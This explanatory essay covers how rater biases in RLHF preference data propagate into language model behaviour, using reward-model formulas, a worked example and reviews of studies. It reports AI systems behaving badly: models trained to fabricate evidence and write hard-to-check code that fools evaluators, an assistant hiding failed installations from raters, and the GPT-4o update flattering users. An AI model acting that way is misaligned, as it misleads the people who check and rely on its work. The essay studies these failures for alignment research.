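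*Whose Gold?* concludes that experts and crowd raters disagree substantially on individual pairs, but that this does not change the ranking of the six models. That is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is best, but less so for training, because a reward model learns from the individual pairs. A stable ranking could also hide a bias shared by both groups, since raters' weakness for a confident style won't favor any model if all six write that way.

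Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the pairs on which MultiPref's raters disagreed, and allowed each disagreement to have several causes. Answer length played a part in 38% of them, formatting in 20% and an ambiguous prompt in 20%. Errors played a part in only 14%, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In one case, a user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace was the better gift, and a rater could prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one without making a mistake.

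Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not raters' errors. That seems right for the necklace question, but their method probably undercounts raters' errors on specialist answers, because the researchers assigned the causes themselves and could count only the errors they noticed. They also compared all four raters together, so their figures can't be used to tell how experts differed from the crowd. Some disagreements attributed to "length" may involve persuasion, since that category would include both a rater who likes detail and one who thinks a longer answer must be better informed.

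### When experts disagree with each other

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented mental health messages. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists shared a detailed scoring guide and had practiced using it together for 90 minutes.

The reliability of the ratings ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Reliability here is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

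The psychiatrists disagreed on the boundaries score because they were applying different rules, quite consistently. One gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where the other gave a 4.

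The low reliability scores also make the disagreement look larger than it would be in preference data. A rater who is always stricter than the others lowers the reliability score, but that strictness mostly cancels out when the rater compares two answers. Reliability also tends to be low when the answers are similar in quality, because there is little real difference to detect. On average, the psychiatrists' ratings deviated by about half a point on a five-point scale. Disagreement was highest on subjects such as suicide and self-harm, but the difference was modest, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for answers about suicide and 0.46 for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

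Experts would still disagree to some extent when comparing answers, though. In interviews, one psychiatrist said the first question was always whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. These two might well choose differently between a cautious answer and a warmer but riskier one, and adding a third expert would not settle which of them was right.

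Experts can also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, 2026) studied nine language-technology and IT specialists who scored business proposals. When the researchers asked for some scores again about three months later, 37.5% were unchanged and the rest moved by one point. The percentages of unchanged, higher and lower scores are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a very small sample.

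Lin and colleagues then adjusted a language model to imitate each specialist. On average it matched the specialists' exact scores 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Giving it the specialist's stated criteria as well as their background made it less accurate for seven of the nine. The specialists may have been using knowledge they couldn't put into words, or the criteria they wrote down later may not have been the ones they used. The model had only eight billion parameters, so a stronger one might have done better.

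Both experts and non-experts disagree more among themselves on difficult items. In *Observational Equivalence*, experts agreed with each other on 93% of texts that different language models labeled the same way, but on only 60% of texts where the models differed. Agreement among attentive non-experts fell similarly. Developers could use disagreement between models to find difficult items, but an expert's verdict on these deserves less confidence than one on an easy item.

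### Error, taste or no opinion

Disagreement between experts and crowd workers most clearly reflects an error when the answers can be checked against something other than the raters' opinions. Wu and Aji knew which answers were wrong because they had planted the mistakes. In medicine, a reference work or a later test result might show which answers are wrong. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence, because people trained in the same theory tend to agree about what it recommends.

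When there is no known answer, a useful test is whether raters would change their choice after checking the relevant fact. A crowd worker who looks up "Floga" and finds nothing will probably stop recommending it, but someone who prefers the 53-word answer about necklaces has no such fact to check. Raters have to check the fact themselves, because an expert's convincing explanation could change their choice even if the expert is wrong.

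Expert and crowd ratings can differ because crowd workers miss errors or because the two groups value different qualities, and many real pairs of answers involve both. Suppose one answer about a tax deadline is friendly and clear but gives the wrong date, while the other is correct but hard to read. A crowd worker who chooses the first may have missed the error or may have valued clarity more, and developers can't tell which from a single preference label. If they replace that worker with an accountant, the new labels may favor the correct date but also reflect the accountant's preferences about writing style.

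Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often give a rating without having any stable opinion, so some ratings may reflect neither an error nor a preference. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

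PluriHarms reports that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts more harmful, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random carelessness would not obviously produce this gap.

But the flipped verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep strict raters even if they are no more careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer would probably have to give raters repeated or equivalent items to identify the inconsistent ones.

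## How a shared rater bias becomes model behaviour in theory

A rater's mistake affects the language model only if the reward model learns it and training then reinforces it. Standard formulas for these two steps predict how a shared preference for fluent wrong answers would change what the language model writes. Because the formulas assume ideal training, they predict the direction of the change better than its size.

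### From choices to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer to a prompt has a reward, and that a rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, then

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which gives 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

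Training a reward model runs this formula backward. If raters choose A with probability P, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly has the gap

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds that raters choose A, so the reward gap is the logarithm of those odds.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but that the reward model never receives. In its example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. A rater's expertise is also hidden context, because the reward model doesn't receive it. If most raters lack domain knowledge, the reward model mostly learns what appeals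 to people who lack it.

### From rewards to answers

In the last step of RLHF, the algorithm looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the base model (the language model as it was before this step). For any one prompt, the ideal solution is

new probability of answer y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here y is any possible answer and r(y) is its reward. β (beta) sets how strongly training favours high rewards, so a weaker penalty means a larger β. Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

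For two answers, Z cancels out. Since exp(r(A) − r(B)) is just the raters' odds of choosing A, the formula becomes

new odds of A against B = base odds × (raters' odds)^β

If β is 1 and the base model writes both answers equally often, the trained model writes A exactly as often as raters chose it. A weaker penalty for drifting from the base model exaggerates the raters' preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and the ideal model always gives the answer that 51% of raters prefer.

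Xiao and colleagues, like many others, use β for the weight of the penalty. The β used here is 1 divided by that weight. They tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which are β values of 10, 2 and 1 here.

### When training makes a behavior more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". The model can agree or correct the mistake.

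Their first theorem applies to any behavior that can be scored answer by answer. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

Cov, the covariance across the base model's answers, is positive when the agreeing answers have a higher average exp(β × r) than the correcting ones. Agreement therefore becomes more common if it is already overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers. If the base model almost always corrects the user, the covariance is close to zero because there are hardly any agreeing answers to amplify.

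Under weak optimization (a small β), exp(β × r) is roughly 1 + β × r, so agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues trace that difference back to the raters. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. They then average these log-odds, giving more weight to answers the base model writes more often. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, this bias statistic is positive exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If the choices fit that model only roughly, a positive statistic still predicts growth as long as it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on those pairs.

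They also looked for this tilt in three public reward models. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a different language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates increased, agreement rose on the tilted prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

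The measured tilt may partly reflect style. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging tone. This makes the effect of agreement harder to isolate, but rewarding tone regardless of accuracy is very close to the problem with fluent explanations.

### What has to hold for fluent wrong answers

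The first theorem also applies if g(y) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, provided that the base model sometimes writes each kind and the wrong answers receive higher rewards. In practice, the second condition means that raters tend to prefer the wrong answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data.

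Raters who like fluency don't necessarily favor wrong answers. If a model explains right answers more fluently than wrong ones, rewarding fluency will make it more accurate. Training increases errors only on prompts where the model's wrong answers are more persuasive than its right ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, lay people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, so a preference for fluency alone may often favor neither.

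Common misconceptions are probably one reason why raters find the wrong answer more persuasive on some prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user because they share the user's false belief, and conjecture that this is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A non-expert who believes that muscle turns into fat might prefer an answer that says so, even if the user hadn't expressed an opinion.

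A related theorem from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) concerns raters who can't see everything an AI has done. For example, an assistant might hide the error messages from a failed installation. A rater who sees no errors may assume that the assistant never tried to install the software, which looks better than a failed attempt. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with such raters optimizes for what looks good to them. If the resulting behavior differs from the best behavior, the AI must be making its work look better than it is, sacrificing real performance to make a good impression, or both.

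A non-expert sees the whole answer but may be unable to tell whether it is true. The theorem applies only if correctness counts as hidden from the rater, which is reasonable for a drug dose but not for an explanation that contradicts itself. Lang and colleagues also describe an unrealistic exception, in which raters reason perfectly and know exactly how the AI behaves, so they can allow for what they can't see. Raters who never find out which answers were right are unlikely to learn to do this.

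### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has two possible answers, a right one with a plain explanation and a wrong one with a fluent explanation. The base model writes the wrong answer 30% of the time. When raters compare the two answers, non-experts choose the wrong one 60% of the time and experts 25% of the time.

If 90% of the raters are non-experts, the pooled rate for the wrong answer is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 25% = 56.5%. The reward gap is ln(0.565 / 0.435), or 0.26 in the wrong answer's favor. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(5 × 0.26), about 3.7. The odds rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 1.58, so the model now writes the wrong answer about 61% of the time instead of 30%, although its raters were only slightly more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one.

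If half the raters are experts, the pooled rate is 42.5%, the reward gap is −0.30, and the wrong answer's share falls to about 9%.

| Non-experts among raters | Raters choosing wrong answer | Reward gap | Wrong answers after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | 0.41 | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 90% | 56.5% | 0.26 | 36% | 61% | 85% |
| 71.4% | 50.0% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
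| 50% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 24% | 9% | 2% |

The tipping point comes when the pooled rate is 50%. If s is the share of non-experts, then 0.60s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.5, so s is 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%. Harder training doesn't move this point, but it does more harm when the share of non-experts is above it.

The tipping point depends heavily on the two invented preference rates. If non-experts chose the wrong answer only 52% of the time, the tipping point would rise to about 93%. On a difficult question where experts chose the wrong answer 40% of the time and non-experts 60%, it would fall to 50%. Developers could change the pooled rate without hiring anyone by giving experts' ratings more weight.

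### Why more raters do not help

The usual case for asking more people comes from a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. It assumes that people vote independently between two options and that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. The larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, and with enough voters this becomes almost certain. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that if each voter is instead more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

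The non-experts in the example are wrong 60% of the time. A majority of five of them picks the wrong answer 68% of the time:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

With 25 non-experts the figure is about 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who are usually right may still be wrong most of the time on misleading cases, such as trials where lying witnesses seem honest. A prompt is misleading in the same way when the wrong answer has a better explanation than the right one. Raters can therefore pass a general accuracy check while most of them are reliably wrong on such prompts.

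Majority voting can even make training worse. When 90% of raters are non-experts, a randomly chosen rater picks the wrong answer 56.5% of the time, and a majority of five randomly chosen raters picks it 62% of the time. If developers train the reward model on majority votes, the model trained with β = 5 gives the wrong answer about 83% of the time, compared with 61% if they use individual votes.

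A shared bias can affect model behaviour even if raters don't influence each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes a shift in the average rating from correlation between raters. The paper offers a hypothesis, but no direct evidence, that stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. Its calculation applies to any shared bias. If a fraction f of ratings shifts by an average of δ, the pooled rate shifts by f × δ, regardless of how many raters there are or whether their errors are correlated. In the worked example, f is 0.9 and δ is the 35-point gap between experts and non-experts, so the pooled rate rises from 25% to 56.5%.

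Correlation between ratings also makes a large dataset less informative than it looks. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A developer who measured the raters' bias would therefore get a much less certain result than 1,000 independent raters would give.

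### Random error

Random error weakens a reward signal without reversing it. Suppose the non-experts in the example guessed instead of leaning toward the wrong answer. With 90% guessing and 10% expert, the pooled rate for the wrong answer would be 47.5%, and training with β = 5 would reduce that answer's share from 30% to about 21%. The guesses would cancel out, so the few experts would still decide the direction. In the original example, the shared bias outweighed the experts and doubled the wrong answer's share.

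Randomly flipping labels has a similar effect. If experts choose the wrong answer 25% of the time and 30% of their labels are flipped, the share of wrong labels rises to 40%, which is still below half.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested the effect of flipped labels on four preference datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Their predictions moved toward 50% but generally did not reverse. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels chose the better answer in about 80% of test pairs, and one trained with 75% random labels still did so in 72%. Accuracy fell more on difficult conversations, so random errors may do more damage where the signal is already weak.

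These experiments spread errors evenly, but real raters' errors are unlikely to be even. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. A dataset could remain useful with 30% of its labels flipped at random and still be badly wrong on a narrow set of medical questions where most raters make the same mistake.

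### A penalty that needs to know the answer

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that stops sycophancy from growing. It subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. This method changes the outcome of ordinary RLHF less than any other method that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's level.

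In the worked example, with wrong answers in place of agreeing ones, the penalty is the reward gap, 0.26. Subtracting it returns the wrong answer's share to 30%, so the model is no more accurate than it was before.

To apply the penalty, developers have to detect when an answer agrees with the user and know that the user's belief is false. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model as a judge, a trained classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. They warn that any detector will make mistakes and that training may exploit those mistakes. They did not test the penalty in training.

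Fluent wrong answers are harder to detect, because the detector would have to recognize the error. A developer who could reliably do that could reward correct answers directly. Penalizing fluency instead would also lower the scores of correct answers that are well explained.

### Where the simple model breaks down

Real models write many kinds of wrong answer, and an average over them can hide the kinds that raters prefer to the right answer. Suppose nine in ten of the wrong answers are fluent and each beats the right answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is so obviously dangerous that raters choose it only 1% of the time. Wrong answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the bias statistic gives an overwhelming defeat much more weight than a narrow win, so it comes to −0.09, which implies that wrong answers will become rarer.

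They do at first, but only while β is below about 0.1. Harder training removes the dangerous answer and favors the fluent ones. At β = 5, the total share of wrong answers has risen from 30% to about 75%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that raters can prefer one group of answers in most comparisons while the learned reward favors the other group on average. They also prove that the direction of a change can reverse as optimization gets stronger.

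A third answer can also change which of the first two the reward model scores higher. In a hypothetical example, raters compare a right answer, a fluent wrong answer, and a bare answer that states the same wrong conclusion without reasons. They choose the right answer over the fluent one 55% of the time and over the bare one 60% of the time. They choose the fluent answer over the bare one 95% of the time. The right answer wins both of its matchups, but its average win rate is 57.5%, compared with 70% for the fluent wrong answer.

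Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, as the Borda count voting rule does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this rule can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. In this example, the fluent wrong answer gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the right one. A pool of raters on the safe side of the 71% tipping point could therefore still produce a reward model that favors the wrong answer.

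The formulas also assume one fixed reward, unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. In practice, training can lead a model to write answers unlike any that raters compared, and the reward model's scores for such answers are less reliable. Developers may then collect new comparisons and train another reward model. This can correct accidental errors in the scores, but if the same kind of raters make the new comparisons, the new data will contain the same shared bias.

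Finally, the example assumes that the reward model cannot detect which answer is correct, so it can only reproduce the raters' preference between the two. A real reward model is itself a language model and may be able to detect that the fluent answer is wrong. If raters choose correct answers on most other prompts, it could learn to reward correctness in general and score the correct answer higher here than the raters would. But if fluent answers are usually correct in the training data, rewarding fluency would predict the raters' choices almost as well on those prompts, and better on the prompts where they were fooled. Whether a reward model learns to reward correctness or fluency depends on its training data and what it has already learned, and the theory does not settle it.

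## Training experiments and deployed systems

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the theory by training small language models and asking people to judge answers from before and after training. People accepted many more wrong answers afterward, while the models were hardly more accurate. A later reanalysis found serious problems in the study's design, though researchers often cite it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

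### Training a model to win approval

The experiment used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the second, another model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

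Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task: a task-specific one that imitated people's judgments of answers with arguments, and a general one that learned from votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the language model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This crude signal correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than actual correctness did (0.49).

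Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators and paid them more for correct judgments. For the reading task, they hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. The readers could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

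The table shows what changed after training. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures cover the same questions.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
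| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how people's acceptance of right answers changed. If accuracy stayed the same, the change in approvals is the extra right answers accepted plus the extra wrong ones, and the change in people's errors is the extra wrong answers accepted minus the extra right ones. By this estimate, nearly all the additional approvals in programming went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted rose by about 11 percentage points, and the share that were right and accepted fell by about 5 points.

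This is worse than in most of the experiments on lay people, where explanations raised acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones. Here the evaluators became more willing to agree and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance. Part of this may come from the scoring, which counted "not sure" as a rejection, and so as an error when the answer was right.

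Chance in who was recruited is unlikely to explain the results, because error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three settings. The programming result, however, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators also did not try less hard with the trained version of the model. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version.

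### The tactics

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Some of the earlier evidence was irrelevant or made no sense, but the later evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who checked the quotation.

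After training, the model no longer drifted from defending one answer to defending the other, as it sometimes had before. In the study by Kim and colleagues, self-contradiction was one of the few flaws lay people caught without knowing the subject, so this change removed a cue that non-experts particularly need.

The programs changed in similar ways. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and it contained fewer of the common mistakes that programmers look for first. Evaluators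 who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which were simple.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading programs by training a probe on the model's internal activations. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a hidden trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. This casts doubt on using probes to penalize sycophancy or fluent errors, though one small model is limited evidence.

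As a check, the researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and fully correct programs. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less, so flaws in the original rewards probably caused most of the damage. On the reading task, though, the model trained with the perfect reward didn't learn to explain itself well, and evaluators were often left unsure.

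The experiment can't show whether domain experts would have resisted better, because Wen and colleagues did not vary expertise. The programmers were all fairly skilled and the readers needed no special knowledge, but both groups were short of time. The experiment also had no condition with answers without explanations, so it measured how much training increased the output's persuasiveness, not how easily people are persuaded.

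### A reward model that could not see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) reports that when they reran the code for the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of questions, either "A" or "B" depending on the run.

A possible reason, based on the code, is that the language model saw only the opening of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged the opening insufficient to answer 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. The reward model saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, with none of the passage. The language model therefore usually lacked the information to work out the right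 answer, and the reward model had no way to check it, so training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

The original paper doesn't discuss either limitation. A table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, which did include part of it, so few readers would have noticed the problem from the table.

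Chandna and colleagues then repaired one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which handles much longer texts, and had the language model reason before answering instead of after. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The repaired model showed no sign of reward hacking, which here means gaining reward while losing accuracy.

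In another run, Chandna and colleagues again withheld most of the text but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. Missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, although they attribute the reward hacking entirely to it in their summary. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered too, and the researchers did not test which.

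Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking more narrowly than the original claim by Wen and colleagues, who reported that accuracy hardly changed while people became easier to fool. A model whose accuracy stays flat could still be learning to sound more convincing. Only human judges could show whether it was, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

They also didn't rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although its reward model had the same blind spot. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their academic budget was small. They did inspect the programming setup. It cut the problem description short in about a third of cases, and its tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming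 result.

### The reply, and what survives

An online version of the critique includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article, but never instructed the language model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, although the leading laboratories probably have the resources to avoid it. They call the experiment a "model organism," a simplified case for studying a problem, and accept that people may disagree about where unintended deception begins.

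The comparison with busy raters is only partly fair, because a busy rater can still search a passage for a name or check a quotation, as the evaluators in the experiment could. Judges in the earlier research that inspired the setup also couldn't read the whole story, but they had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A shortage of raters' time also wouldn't stop a language model from reading the passage it is supposed to answer questions about. The original paper presented its training as standard practice, but that claim isn't true of the reading task.

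The human measurements remain valid for the models that people actually judged. After training, those models fooled a group of reasonably diligent people much more often. The programming result is the stronger part of the evidence, because rewarding a model for passing two easy tests plausibly imitates hurried checking. The people in that experiment knew how to program, so the result is better evidence about the effects of limited effort than about those of ignorance.

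The repaired run is fairly encouraging. A reward model trained on public votes helped raise accuracy by 23 points once it had access to the passage. Its prompt also helped by instructing it to judge correctness and to distrust quotations that did not match the story. Still, the run suggests that a reward model can learn to favor right answers from ordinary preference data if its input includes the evidence. A question about a drug dose usually comes without a passage containing the answer, so the reward model would need to have learned the dose already.

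Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say feedback from users, which they distinguish from the ratings of paid annotators, has already caused this in real products.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case is the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

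Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these impressions because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

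The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI had changed the training to give users' approval more influence, then judged the result partly by users' approval. If users like agreeable answers too much, the training and the test will have the same bias, and the test will show an improvement.

The experts in this episode were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior well. Their expertise was in AI rather than in medicine or law. They noticed the problem only vaguely, and OpenAI overruled them, so the episode is not a clear case of experts succeeding where the crowd failed.

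The update that added the thumbs-up signal also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. That account fits the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, but OpenAI did not publish a version of the model trained without user feedback, so it is unclear how much of the shift that feedback caused. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

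### Users are not paid raters

Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers about their own marriages, symptoms and business plans, and have a personal reason to like answers that agree with them. Users can also choose whether to rate an answer, so the ratings come disproportionately from people who felt strongly about it.

Users are in some ways better placed than raters to judge a response. They know what they meant by the question, and they may find out whether the code ran or the recipe worked. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users discover many mistakes only later, if ever, while flattery feels good right away.

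Flattery can win approval even from people who know the subject. A cardiologist who asks ChatGPT about a business idea may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, and so may an investor, who knows more about business. The GPT-4o episode therefore shows that training on approval can change a deployed model's behavior, but not that non-experts' approval is more dangerous than experts'. To test that, OpenAI would have needed to train one version of the model on experts' clicks and another on non-experts' clicks, using the same answers.

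### Public votes and writing style

Arena's voters write their own prompts and work for free, like ordinary users, but they compare two anonymous answers, like many paid raters. The site, called LMArena for a time, turns their votes into a public ranking. Its operators say that voters' preferences have already changed how models are trained. The general reward model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues was trained on these votes.

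Arena's researchers have tried to separate what voters think of an answer's content from what they think of its presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), did this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ × z)))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how much voters care about that difference. In practice there are separate terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. The length term is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

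Fitting the formula to the votes gives each model a strength estimate that excludes credit for these features. Length mattered far more than the other three. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

The adjustment doesn't show that voters were fooled, because longer answers may contain more useful information. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step. Controlling for length removes some of the credit for good explanations as well as for padding. To test whether length itself swayed voters, an experiment would have to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

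Tone matters as well. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, perhaps because some users ask chatbots to insult them. These figures are observational too, and models with a more positive tone may also give better answers.

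A small share of biased labels can pass labelers' tastes on to a model. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of reward models' preferences for formatting, found a significant bias even when less than 1% of the data was biased.

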